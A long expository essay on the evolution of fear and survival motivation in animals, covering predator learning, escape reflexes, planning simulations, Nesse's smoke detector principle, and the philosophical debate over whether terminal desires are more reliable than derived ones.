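A narrow escape can correct this, but only if something about it was bad for the gazelle, such as the pain of the claws or the fear of being chased. If a gazelle felt neither pain nor fear, and nothing else about the chase bothered it, it would have no more reason to avoid the next lion than if the first lion had been asleep. Learning about deadly dangers therefore depends on built-in aversions to things that usually happen before death or instead of it.

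An aversion to death itself, unlike an aversion to particular dangers, would not protect an animal that learned only from its own past rewards. If its reward function gave an enormous penalty for dying and no penalty for anything else, the penalty would come when the animal could no longer learn. Only an animal able to foresee the penalty could benefit from it.

Selection avoids this problem because it acts on populations. It can make most gazelles run from lions even though no gazelle can learn from being killed. Selection acts on every species, including plants and bacteria, which don't need to feel or remember anything to benefit from it. But it works slowly, and only for dangers that recur over many generations, which is why island birds could be so tame around people.

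### Near misses

It isn't obvious how much selection has to build in. Fanselow thinks storing a description of every predator, in every variation, would put an enormous burden on the genes. In his view, evolution mostly gave animals ready-made defence reactions and the ability to learn very quickly when to use them, often from a single bad experience.

Fanselow also questions whether an animal's reaction to something new must be innate. Rats freeze after their first electric shock, and researchers long assumed that the shock itself caused this. But if the shock comes as soon as a rat enters the box, the rat doesn't freeze afterwards. It seems to need a little time to take in the box before it can connect the box with the shock. Similarly, rats freeze when a cat joins them in a chamber, but not when rat and cat are put in together.

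In another experiment that Fanselow describes, a Lego robot surged towards rats that were looking for food. The rats defended themselves the first time, although their ancestors had never encountered such a robot. He concludes that they must have learned to recognise the threat on the spot. Rats may instead have a built-in aversion to anything large that rushes at them, which would protect them from robots as well as cats.

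How well rats learn from a near miss also depends on where it happens. In *Ecological analysis of Pavlovian fear conditioning in rats*, hungry rats left a nest to collect food, and some heard a tone and received a shock just before they reached it. They fled, but on later days they kept collecting food while the tone played. In an ordinary laboratory chamber, other rats learned to freeze at the same tone after one shock. A third group was shocked as a model owl lunged at them, and these rats fled the next time they heard any tone, even one they had never heard before. The researchers suggest the attack had made them more fearful in general. One reviewer pointed out that the rats that kept feeding might have learned to fear the tone without showing it.

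Animals can experiment more safely when no predator is close. Fanselow reports that rats that face danger while feeding rearrange their meals to spend less time exposed but still eat about as much. A bad meal schedule rarely kills a rat straight away, so the rat can adjust it over time.

When wolves and grizzly bears returned to the Yellowstone area after about 50 years away, researchers were able to study in moose whether wild animals can recover a lost fear. At first the moose did not treat the predators as threats, according to the Wildlife Conservation Society's *Yellowstone Moose Have Lost Some Spring in Their Step* (2001). Wong, a science journalist, reports that moose from predator-free areas were six times less likely to recognise the sounds and smells of predators than moose in Alaska, where the predators had never left.

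Berger, Swenson and Persson (2001), in *Recolonizing carnivores and naive prey*, found that moose mothers who had lost young to wolves became extremely sensitive to wolf howls, and concluded that moose could adjust within a single generation. A mother can learn from her calf's death because her built-in attachment to the calf makes losing it very bad for her, and she is still alive to act differently next time.

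Not all moose have adjusted so quickly. Wolves have also returned to Scandinavia. *Cross-continental differences in patterns of predation* reports that they kill moose more successfully there than in North America. The researchers found no sign that moose had become harder to catch, even where wolves had lived for up to 21 years. They attribute the difference between the continents to the pressure that predators and human hunters put on moose during the twentieth century. Evidently, a population that can learn from losses doesn't always do so.

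### Learning from other animals' fear

An animal takes less risk if it can learn from another animal's encounter with a danger. Monkeys learn to fear snakes this way, but they don't learn to fear everything equally easily.

In 1970, Seligman proposed that evolution prepares each species to learn some connections more easily than others. His paper, later published in Spanish as *Sobre la generalidad de las leyes del aprendizaje*, describes a range from "prepared" connections, which animals learn easily, to "contraprepared" ones, which they learn with great difficulty or not at all. Rats are prepared to connect taste with illness. Cats have trouble learning to lick themselves to escape from a box, and dogs don't learn to yawn for food.

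In 1971 Seligman applied the idea to phobias. Many people are terrified of snakes, spiders or heights, but few have phobias of electrical outlets, guns or knives, which can also kill. Experimenters tested the idea by pairing pictures of snakes or flowers with mild shocks and measuring how much people sweated. The reaction to snakes usually lasted longer than the reaction to flowers, though some studies failed to find this. The people in the experiments had also grown up hearing that snakes were dangerous, which might explain the difference.

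Studies of laboratory monkeys avoid that problem because the monkeys may never have seen a snake. Susan Mineka found that rhesus monkeys from the wild were intensely afraid of snakes, but those raised in the laboratory generally were not. The laboratory monkeys became afraid after watching another monkey react fearfully to a snake, and Mineka and Cook found that one session could be enough.

In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) then tested whether monkeys would learn to fear flowers as readily as snakes. They filmed monkeys reacting with terror to a live snake and a very large toy snake, then edited the film so that the same reactions seemed to be to either a smaller toy snake or artificial flowers. Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys each watched one version over 12 sessions.

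To measure fear, the experimenters put food behind a toy snake, some flowers or a wooden block, and timed how long each monkey took to reach over the object. Before the films, both groups reached quickly. Afterwards, the monkeys that had watched the snake version hesitated at the toy snakes and showed more signs of distress, such as grimacing or clutching the cage. The monkeys that had watched the flower version still reached over the flowers without hesitation.

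In an earlier experiment, monkeys had learned to use the filmed flowers as a signal for food about as quickly as they learned to use toy snakes, so the monkeys had not simply failed to notice the flowers. Cook and Mineka repeated the comparison with a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit in 20 monkeys. The monkeys learned to fear the crocodile but not the rabbit, so the bias isn't limited to snakes and doesn't cover all animals.

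Monkeys seem to have evolved to fear some things easily, but which of them a particular monkey fears depends on its experience. This saves a monkey in a snake-free forest from wasting time on harmless vines. Experiences other than watching other monkeys can also produce the fear. Fanselow cites a study in which laboratory-reared squirrel monkeys feared snakes if their early diet had included live insects, even though nobody had shown them a frightened monkey.

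Fanselow takes the monkey studies as evidence against built-in fears, since the laboratory monkeys were not afraid at first. But monkeys that have seen neither snakes nor flowers learn to fear snakes more easily, so genes must still contribute some rough information about what is dangerous, even if they don't produce the fear alone.

Social learning also requires an adult that already has the fear, as when a young monkey learns from an older one. When a new predator arrives on an island, the young birds have no frightened adults to copy.

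### Inference

Humans can also work out that something would kill them. Someone who hears that a mushroom is deadly can avoid it without having been poisoned or seen anyone die. Other animals may have a little of this ability. A monkey might use it after seeing a leopard kill a companion, for example. But the experiments with snakes and flowers don't show such reasoning, because a monkey could pick up another's fear without understanding what a snake can do.

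Inference can replace trial and error only if people have evidence of the danger and a reason to avoid it. They can infer that a mushroom is deadly if others have died from eating it or chemists have found a poison in it. For this to give them a reason to avoid the mushroom, they also have to care about something that dying would prevent.

A correct inference also doesn't always change what a person fears. Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, propose that humans and other mammals have an evolved fear system that works automatically and is "relatively impenetrable to cognitive control". This would explain why people can be terrified of a snake they know is harmless, and why they rarely develop a phobia of electrical outlets even though they know outlets can kill.

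But inference can also protect people from dangers that have never killed anyone. An engineer can calculate that a new type of reactor would kill its operators, and change the design before anyone builds it. Natural selection could not have prepared the engineer for that reactor, and there would be no survivors whose fear the engineer could copy.

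## Since the 1980s: speed, energy and the cost of a missed danger

A gazelle that hears a rustle in the grass may have a second or two to respond, while an engineer may have months to work out that a reactor would kill its operators. Even if the gazelle could reason its way to the right response, a lion might reach it first, and reasoning would take energy and attention away from feeding. Since the 1980s, researchers have measured how fast animals escape, compared brain activity during quick and slow attacks, and simulated prey that plan. Others have worked out how cautious an animal should be when it can't tell whether a predator is there.

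### From the nest to the strike

In 1988, Fanselow and Laurie Lester proposed that an animal's defences change as an attack becomes more imminent. *The ecology of human fear* (Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues, 2015) describes four stages. At first the animal is somewhere safe, such as its nest. When it goes out to feed or mate, it might meet a predator at any time, so it becomes more alert. If it detects a predator that has not yet attacked, it often freezes, which makes it harder to see. Once the predator attacks, the animal runs, or fights if it cannot get away. The defence reactions that Bolles described belong mostly to the last two stages.

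A rat can respond to the same cat with any of these defences, depending on how likely an attack is. Rats can rearrange their meals to avoid danger and still eat about as much, but *Adaptation of Threat Responses Within the Negative Valence Framework* reports that this worked only while electric shocks were rare. When shocks became more likely, the rats ate less and lost weight. They cut back at about the same probability of shock that makes rats freeze.

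Mobbs and colleagues extended the sequence to humans in what they call the survival optimization system. Much of it operates before any danger appears. People imagine how they might run into a threat, choose a way to avoid it, and make their surroundings safer. If something suspicious turns up, they decide whether they can ignore it. If not, they watch it, predict what it will do and look for a way out. Fast, built-in reactions take over only when an attack is under way.

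Mobbs and colleagues also discuss an equation by the ecologists Steven Lima and Lawrence Dill, which helps to show what fast reactions can and cannot achieve. The probability that a predator kills an animal over some period is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*αdT*)

where *α* is how often the animal encounters predators, *d* is the probability that an encounter kills it, and *T* is how long it is exposed. Suppose a gazelle meets a lion once every ten hours on average, dies in one encounter out of five, and spends five hours in the open. Then *αdT* is 0.1 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.1, and its chance of dying is about 9.5%. Halving any one of the three quantities reduces this to about 4.9%.

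Running faster or sooner can reduce only *d*. An animal that plans can also reduce *α* and *T* by feeding somewhere else or for less time, and it can plan while no lion is near. So the argument from speed applies mainly to the last moments of an encounter. Much of what keeps an animal alive happens earlier, when an animal that can think has time to do so.

### How fast an escape can be

Fish have some of the fastest known escape reactions among vertebrates. Most fish have a pair of giant nerve cells in the brainstem, called Mauthner cells, which receive signals from the ears and from organs that detect movement in the water. *Behavioral pieces of neuroethological puzzles* explains that an attack from the left activates the left Mauthner cell, which makes the muscles on the right side contract, while other cells keep the muscles on the left from contracting at the same time. The fish bends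 away from the attack into a C shape, then flips its tail and shoots off. According to *Principles Governing Locomotion in Vertebrates*, a single impulse in one Mauthner cell is usually enough to trigger this response.

*Fast-starting after a breath* reports that startled catfish took between 8.3 and 54.2 milliseconds to start moving their heads. In 29% of the responses the delay was 12.5 milliseconds or less, which probably means that a Mauthner cell triggered them. *Development of the Acoustically Evoked Behavioral Response in Larval Plainfin Midshipman Fish* notes that fish without Mauthner cells often take much longer to react. A predator lunging at five metres per second covers about 6 centimetres in 12.5 milliseconds, and five metres in one second, which would be quick for a deliberate decision.

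Such a simple reaction is also easy to exploit. The tentacled snake, which hunts fish in Southeast Asia, twitches its body on one side of a fish so that the fish turns away from the twitch and towards the snake's mouth. The fish would do better if it had the ability and the time to consider where the snake's head was.

Mammals don't have Mauthner cells, but they have a short neural pathway that triggers escape from what the eye sees. When a dark disc expands above a mouse, looking like a diving hawk getting closer, the eye sends signals to the superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain. *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* describes a direct connection from there to the periaqueductal grey, another part of the midbrain, which starts the escape. This pathway doesn't pass through the cortex, where the brain does most of its planning.

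Even so, animals often wait before they flee. In 1986, Ron Ydenberg and Lawrence Dill criticised earlier researchers for assuming that an animal runs as soon as it notices a predator. They argued that the animal may have been watching the predator for some time. Leaving early means giving up food, while staying becomes more dangerous as the predator gets closer, so the best time to leave is when the danger of staying begins to outweigh the loss of food.

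The fast route also works for dangers that an animal has learned about. *Dorsal premammillary projection to periaqueductal gray controls escape vigor* reports that when researchers suppressed a group of cells that sends signals to the periaqueductal grey, mice ran more slowly from both innate and learned threats. The need for speed explains why a response has to be ready before the danger arrives, but it doesn't show that the response has to be innate. A person who understands fires can practise leaving a building until they do it without thinking. A gazelle that reasoned well might prepare for lions in the same way, if it learned about them before meeting one.

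### Quick and slow attacks in the human brain

In *How cognitive and reactive fear circuits optimize escape decisions in humans*, Qi, Hassabis and colleagues (2018) studied people playing a game in a brain scanner. A coloured shape, the "predator", moved slowly towards the player's triangle, then sped up to attack, typically after 4 to 10 seconds. Players earned more money the longer they waited before fleeing, but got a painful shock to the hand if the predator caught them. They could tell from the predator's colour whether it tended to attack early, from far away, or late, from close up. An early attack forced them to decide quickly.

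In the two seconds before players fled from the quick attackers, activity increased in the periaqueductal grey and in the midcingulate cortex, which helps to control movement. Before they fled from the slow attackers, it increased in the hippocampus, the posterior cingulate cortex and part of the prefrontal cortex. These areas contribute to memory, judging risk and making flexible decisions. Players also fled earlier when the shock would be stronger, but only from the slow attackers. Qi and colleagues take this to mean that people weighed the danger when they had time. Another possible reason is that the quick attackers attacked early, which left players little room to vary when they fled.

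In an older experiment, described in *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward*, people tried to escape through a maze from a virtual predator that could shock them. While it was far away, parts of the prefrontal cortex were active and people reported little distress. As it closed in, prefrontal activity fell and the periaqueductal grey became active. In a follow-up study, people made more wrong moves when a shock was imminent, which allowed the predator to catch them. *Endogenous opioid system modulates proximal and distal threat signals* reports that people felt more fear the closer a snake was, and that greater fear went with more activity in the brainstem and in areas that control movement.

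Quick escapes are still more flexible in humans than in fish. In *Functional sophistication in human escape*, people ran from simulated attackers at an average of about 1.9 metres per second if the attacker was fast and 1.4 or less if it was slow. When they had more time before the attacker would reach them, they ran more slowly and turned their heads more towards it. Qi and colleagues found that even decisions about fast attackers varied in quality. Players whose timing came closer to the best balance of money against shocks had more activity in the midcingulate cortex.

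These experiments support the idea that people rely on different brain areas when they have less time. They do not compare fear with reasoning without fear, because every participant was trying to avoid pain. In *The ethological deconstruction of fear(s)*, Mobbs distinguishes "reactive fear", when there is almost no time to think, from "cognitive fear", when a person has time to plan an escape and understand how bad the situation is. On this account, people with time to plan are still afraid. In *Slow escape decisions are swayed by trait anxiety*, Fung, Qi and colleagues found that a person's general tendency to be anxious affects slower escape decisions.

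### When planning helps prey

Planning might save more animals than habit if the animals had time to plan. Mugan and MacIver (2020) tested this in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* by simulating a prey animal on a 15-by-15 grid. The prey had to reach a safe square at least 14 moves away before a predator caught it. The predator moved about 1.5 times as fast as the prey on average. It chased the prey three-quarters of the time and moved at random otherwise.

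Some of the prey planned each move by imagining sequences of their own moves and the predator's replies, then choosing the move that seemed best. The most thorough planners considered 5,000 imagined states, which let them look about six moves ahead. With four directions to choose from, there are 4,096 sequences of six moves but about 268 million sequences of 14, so planning time rises very quickly with the number of moves ahead. Other prey acted by habit. They picked from routes that had led to safety before, favouring the most successful, and followed the chosen route to the end whatever the predator did.

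In open terrain, habit did about as well as planning, no matter how far the prey could see. Mugan and MacIver then added obstacles, which blocked both movement and sight. They generated 20 layouts at each of ten levels of clutter, measured by entropy, which is 0 for an empty grid and rises as more squares are blocked. The percentages below are their entropy values converted to the share of squares that contain an obstacle.

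| Terrain | Entropy | Squares with an obstacle | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.0–0.3 | up to about 5% | no significant difference |
| Patchy | 0.4–0.6 | about 8–15% | planners survived more often (*p* < 0.0001) |
| Dense | 0.7–0.9 | about 19–32% | no significant difference |

In open terrain, nearly all successful prey kept to the edges, and dense terrain offered few routes. A memorised route was good enough in both. Patchy terrain, which resembles savanna, gave the prey many routes, and the best one depended on where the predator went. Prey that planned hid behind obstacles and sometimes moved back and forth there until the predator had gone the wrong way. When Mugan and MacIver restricted how far the prey could see in this terrain, planners did much worse and stopped using these tactics.

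Mugan and MacIver estimate that vertebrates could see about 100 times as far after they moved onto land. A fish often has about a second to respond to something it sees, whereas a land animal may have much longer. This difference may help explain why fish rely so heavily on reflexes. *A short natural history of mental time travels* also links the short range of sight in water to the Mauthner cells.

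Some prey combined the two methods. They followed habits in parts of the grid with few connections to other squares, and planned when they entered more open, connected areas. Their survival rate did not differ significantly from that of prey that always planned. An animal that can plan may therefore need to do so only at certain points.

The simulation made survival easier for both kinds of prey than it would be in the wild. The planners had a perfect map and an accurate model of the predator's behavior, and the predator waited while they thought. Real predators don't wait, so the true advantage of planning is probably smaller, especially at close range. The prey that relied on habit used routes that had already worked for the best planners, so they never had to find a safe route by trial and error, which would have killed many of them.

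Mugan and MacIver also gave both kinds of prey the same goal. Their results show when planning helps, but not whether a planner does better if it values survival for its own sake. A gazelle trying to escape for the sake of its calf would face the same maze and have the same best route.

### Why most alarms are false

Animals also have to decide whether there is anything to flee from. A gazelle that hears a rustle can err by running when there is no lion, which wastes energy and feeding time, or by staying when there is one. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse, who has written about the evolution of bodily defences, worked out when it should run.

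Let *F* be the cost of fleeing, *C* the cost of staying when a lion is there, and *p* the probability that the rustle came from a lion. Suppose for now that fleeing always works. The gazelle then pays *F* every time it runs, with or without a lion. If it stays, it pays nothing when there is no lion and *C* when there is one, so staying costs *pC* on average. Running is better when *F* is less than *pC*, which is the same as

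*p* > *F*/*C*

If fleeing uses 200 calories and failing to flee from a lion does harm equivalent to losing 20,000, a gazelle should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 200/20,000, or 1%. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, gets the same threshold using values of 100 and 10,000.

If a gazelle hears 1,000 rustles, each with a 2% chance of being a lion, running every time uses 200,000 calories, at 200 per flight. Never running loses about 400,000, at 20,000 for each of the roughly 20 lions. Running every time therefore halves the total calories lost, although about 980 of the 1,000 flights are unnecessary. Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because people accept false alarms from burnt toast so that their smoke alarm never misses a fire.

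Nesse concludes from the 1% threshold that 99% of responses will be false alarms. That is true of rustles exactly at the threshold, but an animal also runs from clearer signs of danger. If it runs from 900 faint rustles with a 1% chance of a lion and 100 loud ones with a 50% chance, about 59 of them will be lions and 94% will be false alarms. Most alarms are false as long as weak signs of danger are much more common than strong ones. Better eyesight or hearing can reduce false alarms without making the animal less safe.

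The threshold rises if running doesn't always work. In Edge's *WHAT'S YOUR LAW?* (2004), Nesse gives a more general rule, which compares the drawbacks of a defence with the harm it is expected to prevent. If running prevents only half of the expected damage from a lion, the benefit falls from 20,000 to 10,000 calories and the threshold rises to 2%.

Selection depends on how much fitness an animal loses by dying, although calories are a convenient unit. A young gazelle with many breeding seasons ahead should therefore run from fainter sounds than an old one, if fleeing reduces their fitness equally. A salmon that has already spawned loses almost no fitness if a bear kills it. Hunger can also raise the threshold for fleeing, because a starving animal loses more by leaving its food.

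The rule explains why a healthy fear system can seem excessive. In *Anxiety Disorders in Evolutionary Perspective*, Nesse applies it to panic attacks, many of which could be false alarms from a system working normally. Too little anxiety can also be dangerous. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* cites evidence that people who are not prone to anxiety have more accidents and accidental deaths in early adulthood than people with average anxiety. These groups may also differ in other ways.

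The smoke detector principle explains why animals are so easily frightened, but not why their caution is built in rather than worked out. Johnson (2013) describes the preference for the less harmful mistake as a general principle of engineering, which applies whenever one mistake does more harm than the other and the exact probabilities are unknown. The reasoning gazelle could follow it too. It would set *C* according to how much its calf would lose if the gazelle died, and it would run from most of the same rustles as a gazelle with a built-in alarm.

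Estimating *p* is a harder problem for the reasoner. Nesse, in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, says that an impala doesn't need to calculate anything; it needs only a mechanism that responds to how likely danger is. Selection can tune that mechanism over many generations. A single gazelle would need to hear hundreds of rustles to tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, and if it ran from all of them, it often wouldn't find out which had been lions.

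However, a built-in alarm responds slowly to evidence that there is no danger, as people with a phobia of harmless snakes find. A good reasoner that learned the grass contained only guinea fowl could lower its estimate of the danger at once and go on eating.

### What brains and thinking cost

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses around 20% of its energy at rest. Smaller brains also use a lot of energy, and biologists have selectively bred animals for better brains to find out what the animals lose in exchange.

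Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki spent many generations breeding the fruit flies that best learned which of two foods tasted bitter. In 2003 they reported that the flies' descendants learned better, but that their larvae competed less well when food was scarce. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger or smaller brains relative to their bodies. In 2013 they reported that the two groups' brains differed in size by about 9% after two generations. Large-brained females did better on a test of learning about numbers, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring.

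Because the experimenters chose which animals bred, these experiments are better evidence of a trade-off than comparisons between species, which differ in many other ways. But they measured the disadvantages of learning and of larger brains, and neither flies nor guppies reason about their futures. The experiments help to explain why most animals never evolved the brain that the reasoning gazelle would need. They are less relevant to a species that already has such a brain for other purposes, such as finding food or keeping track of rivals. For that species, thinking about lions takes only extra time, energy and attention.

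That extra time and energy could still add up if an animal worked everything out again at each rustle. Mugan and MacIver point out that planning time grows exponentially with the number of steps, while acting from habit always takes about the same time. But a reasoner with a memory can conclude once that lions are dangerous and remember it, much as people remember that a mushroom is deadly without going back over the evidence.

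The philosopher Armin Schulz argues that reasoning from goals can be more efficient than relying on stored responses. An animal that used only stored responses would need one for every situation that called for different behaviour. Ten levels each of hunger, thirst, distance from cover and distance from a predator would give 10,000 combinations. An animal that worked out what to do from a few goals would need to store far less, and it could adapt more easily when its surroundings changed.

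Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, makes a related case for "preferences", meaning brain states that represent how valuable an action would be in the current situation. These needn't be conscious or involve reasoning, and Spurrett thinks some insects have them. They help an animal choose between things as different as water, food and safety by comparing them on a single scale. An animal with a fixed order of priorities can't make such trade-offs. If safety always came first, it would starve rather than take the slightest risk to get food.

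Spurrett accepts that preferences take resources to produce and use, and that simpler arrangements are sometimes good enough. Sea slugs, for example, eat almost anything, but while they lay eggs they release a hormone that stops them feeding, so they don't need to represent their own eggs as bad food. He also suggests that an animal might switch from feeding to flight whenever the risk passes some threshold, without comparing all its options, and that it might take very urgent actions without comparing any.

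These arguments count against giving an animal only reflexes, not against giving it built-in aversions. The fearful gazelle already has the saving that Schulz describes, because its fear marks the lion as bad but leaves open what to do about it. Replacing that fear with reasoning about its calf would remove one stored value and add several steps of inference. The gazelle could avoid repeating those steps by remembering that lions are bad, but that memory would be another stored value, requiring roughly the same resources as the one it replaced.

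## Since 1998: whether a derived desire can be as dependable as a built-in one

Even if a built-in fear of lions saves a gazelle little energy, it might be more dependable than a desire to stay alive that the gazelle has derived by reasoning. *Unto Others* (1998), by the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, gives the fullest argument that selection favours terminal desires because they are more dependable. The argument is about parents and children, but much of it also applies to survival.

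### Three ways to build a caring parent

Human parents want their children to be healthy and safe. Sober and Wilson asked whether parents want this for its own sake or only as a means to something else. They chose parental care because selection must have shaped it, and because it let them avoid the dispute over whether biological altruism exists. Parents who help their children usually spread their own genes, so nobody doubts that selection could favour the behaviour.

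They compared three designs. An altruistic parent has a terminal desire for the child to do well. A hedonistic parent has terminal desires only to feel pleasure and avoid pain, but feels good when the child does well and bad when it does badly. A pluralistic parent has both kinds of terminal desire.

They judged these designs by their availability, reliability and energetic efficiency. Availability is whether a design existed in some ancestral population, since selection can only spread what is already there. Reliability is how dependably the design produces parental care, which matters because parents who neglect their children may never have grandchildren. Energetic efficiency is how little energy the design takes to build and run.

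Sober and Wilson thought that altruism and hedonism were about equal in availability and energy use, because both use beliefs and desires and differ only in what the parent wants. For example, Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, notes that representing someone else eating ice cream should take no more effort than representing oneself eating it. The choice between altruism and hedonism therefore depended on which was more reliable.

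Stich described two versions of the hedonistic parent's reasoning. In one, she believes that she will feel bad later if she doesn't help her child. In the other, the child's trouble makes her feel bad now, and she believes that helping will end the feeling. Either way, her desire to help depends on a belief about her own feelings. An altruistic parent also needs beliefs, for example that the baby is hungry and that milk will help, but she doesn't need to believe that helping will benefit her.

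Suppose the hedonistic parent gets up every night for a crying baby, expecting to feel better, but feels worse. If she learns from experience, she will become less inclined to get up. Sober and Wilson concluded that her desire to help would last only if she were "trapped by an unalterable illusion".

Stich pointed out that what she learns depends on why she thinks she was disappointed. She might decide that the baby was cold rather than hungry, and go on believing that helping makes her feel better. But he agreed that evidence, even misleading evidence, could undermine this belief, and so could a theory she picked up somewhere else. She would then stop looking after her child, except by accident, whereas she would still look after it fairly well if its troubles only occasionally failed to make her feel bad.

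### A goat at the edge of a cliff

Sober and Wilson wrote about parental care, and the extension of their argument to survival is not theirs. A hypothetical mountain goat with no fear of heights stays back from cliffs only because it wants to keep eating and believes that a fall would prevent that.

The goat could lose this belief in several ways. It might slip off a few low ledges, land unhurt and find better grass at the bottom. It might see another goat go over a cliff, later notice a similar goat grazing below, and mistake it for the same one. A goat able to form theories might come to believe that goats eat better after they die. In each case it would still want to eat, and correct reasoning from its beliefs would lead it to walk off the edge.

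The goat could also lose the desire that the belief serves. If an illness took away its interest in food, now and in the future, it would have no reason to avoid the edge. A goat that was afraid of heights would step back whether or not it cared about food.

In one respect, the argument is stronger for survival than for parental care. A parent who wrongly stops feeding her baby will hear it cry and can change her mind, but a goat may die before it learns that it was wrong to stop avoiding cliffs.

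In other respects the argument is weaker for the goat. The hedonistic parent's belief is fragile partly because it is often false, since looking after a baby can be miserable. The goat's belief is true, and a goat that sees others fall from cliffs will have plenty of evidence for it. Real goats also want more than food. A goat that lost interest in eating might still want to mate or protect its kid, and either desire would give it a reason to stay alive. A derived desire is steadier when several other desires support it. But all these reasons depend on the belief that a fall would kill the goat, so one mistake about that would remove them all.

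A goat with a terminal desire to live, however strong, could still walk off the cliff if it mistakenly thought that falls were harmless. An aversion to the sight of a steep drop would be more dependable, because it would work even if the goat had no beliefs about death. The reliability argument therefore supports built-in aversions to particular dangers better than it supports a general desire to survive.

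### Fear and backup systems

Stich doubted that reliability would favour the altruistic parent, partly because of how fear evolved. Sober and Wilson had argued that a hedonistic parent's feelings would not always match her beliefs about her child, and that they would also need the right strength, so that seeing her child do well gave her more pleasure than eating chocolate ice cream. Stich replied that fear has the same two drawbacks and evolved anyway. Animals could instead have evolved a terminal desire to protect themselves whenever they believed they were in danger, with no feeling in between. He also credited the philosopher Edouard Machery with the point that an altruistic parent has many terminal desires, so her desire to help her child needs the right strength too.

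This reply matters even more for survival, because there the mechanism is fear. A goat that is afraid of heights resembles the hedonistic parent who feels bad now and acts to end the feeling. It may have no terminal desire to avoid cliffs, only a desire to stop being afraid. But its fear doesn't depend on a belief that staying alive is useful, so this goat doesn't have the weakness of one that cares only about food.

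Stich's example shows that selection can produce a motive that works through feelings, but it doesn't explain why selection did so in this case. Fear also prepares the body to escape and affects what an animal learns, which a desire without feeling might not do. Or fear may simply have evolved first.

Sober and Wilson also argued that a pluralistic parent would be more reliable than a purely hedonistic one, because if one motive failed, the other could still work. Engineers put backup systems in spacecraft for the same reason. If two mechanisms each fail one time in ten, independently of each other, both will fail only one time in a hundred.

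Stich accepted this but pointed out that backups take resources. Many vital systems, including the heart and liver, don't have one. Whether a backup is worth having depends on how its benefit compares with the resources it takes, and Sober and Wilson didn't give figures for either. If a goat relying on reasoning alone had a 2% chance of dying in a fall before it could breed, and a fear of heights halved that chance, the fear would increase the goat's expected number of offspring by about 1%. Selection should then favour the fear only if building and running it reduced that number by less than this. Even an excellent reasoner could benefit from a fear that took very little to maintain.

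### Beliefs that evidence cannot change

Stich's main reply was that some states that work like beliefs can't be lost the way beliefs can. Almost any of a person's ordinary beliefs can give them a reason to adopt or abandon another. But people also seem to have belief-like states that their other beliefs hardly affect. Stich calls these states "sub-doxastic", meaning below the level of belief. People usually can't discover them by introspection, though they play a part in something like inference.

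Grammar is the best-known example. According to the linguist Noam Chomsky, people speak and understand a language by using rules represented in their minds, most of which they could not state. An English speaker could have a mistaken theory about how questions are formed and still form them correctly, because the theory does not affect the rules.

Stich's other example is the "core knowledge" described by the psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke. They propose that children are born with some assumptions about objects and numbers, which guide their early reasoning. Many people later learn theories that contradict these assumptions, but the assumptions still affect how people perform in some experiments.

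A hedonistic parent might have the same kind of fixed conviction that helping her child will make her feel better, and sleepless nights would not weaken it. Her desire to help would still be instrumental, because she would want to help only to feel better, but it would be as dependable as her desire to feel good. The conviction need not be true, since a false one can still help an animal leave descendants. Stich concluded only that Sober and Wilson had not ruled out the possibility that parents are hedonists. Lemos (2004), in *Psychological hedonism, evolutionary biology, and the experience machine*, also judged their evolutionary argument too weak as it stood, although he rejected hedonism for other reasons.

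The goat could also have a fixed belief that a fall would end its feeding. It would then avoid cliffs for as long as it wanted to eat. But evolution would have supplied that belief and protected it from the goat's later reasoning, so the goat would not have worked out for itself that falls are bad.

Stich's reply therefore weakens the case for a terminal desire without showing that animals could safely rely on ordinary reasoning. If the reliability argument is right, animals need something fixed in place, but it could be a belief rather than a desire, and human phobias are partly fixed in this way.

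### Whether a fixed belief would last

Garson replies that the design with a fixed belief is still slightly less reliable, because it has more parts. The altruistic parent needs only a terminal desire for her child's welfare, while Stich's hedonistic parent needs a terminal desire for pleasure, a fixed belief that connects it to the child, and the desire that results from them. For example, a mutation could stop the belief from developing. Garson adds that even a very small difference in fitness can have large effects over enough time.

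Counting parts may exaggerate the difference. A goat needs a desire to eat anyway, so a fixed belief about falls would add only one part, just as a fear of heights would. But the belief would be useless whenever the goat stopped caring about food. It might also be harder for genes to specify, because they would have to link falling to the end of all future meals, and Turner thinks genes cannot easily locate such abstract ideas in a brain. A fear of heights could instead respond to the way a steep drop looks.

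Schulz (2013), in *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither?*, accepts that a fixed belief could make a hedonistic parent as reliable as an altruistic one, but argues that the arrangement would not last. He thinks beliefs and desires have an advantage over reflexes because they simplify complicated decisions. A fixed belief that always leads from the same desire to the same further desire does little to simplify them. An animal could skip the step by having the further desire directly, or a reflex if the situation always calls for the same response. Schulz therefore expects the fixed belief to be a "temporary stepping stone" to a direct desire or a reflex.

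Grammar and core knowledge, two apparent counterexamples, are fixed and don't look temporary. People use them in a huge variety of sentences and situations, so they would be much harder to replace than a fixed belief whose only role was to keep a goat away from cliffs.

In a later paper, *Altruism, egoism, or neither*, Schulz (2016) turns from reliability to the speed of a decision and the concentration it requires. An animal that helps others only when it has worked out that helping serves its own interests will often decide more slowly, and with more effort, than one that simply wants to help. This creates evolutionary pressure against relying on self-interest alone. The same pressure can produce animals that help by reflex, so it doesn't guarantee that terminal desires will evolve.

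Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, describe when each source of a desire to help is likely to be best. An innate desire suits easily recognised situations where helping has been useful in every generation but the best way to help varies too much for a reflex. A learned desire suits situations where the value of helping differs between generations but stays fairly stable within a lifetime. They suggest that soldiers come to care about their comrades this way, through training and combat. Reasoning from self-interest is the most flexible source, but it takes the most thought, and animals often know too little to do it well. For instance, they may be unable to tell whether a stranger will return a favour.

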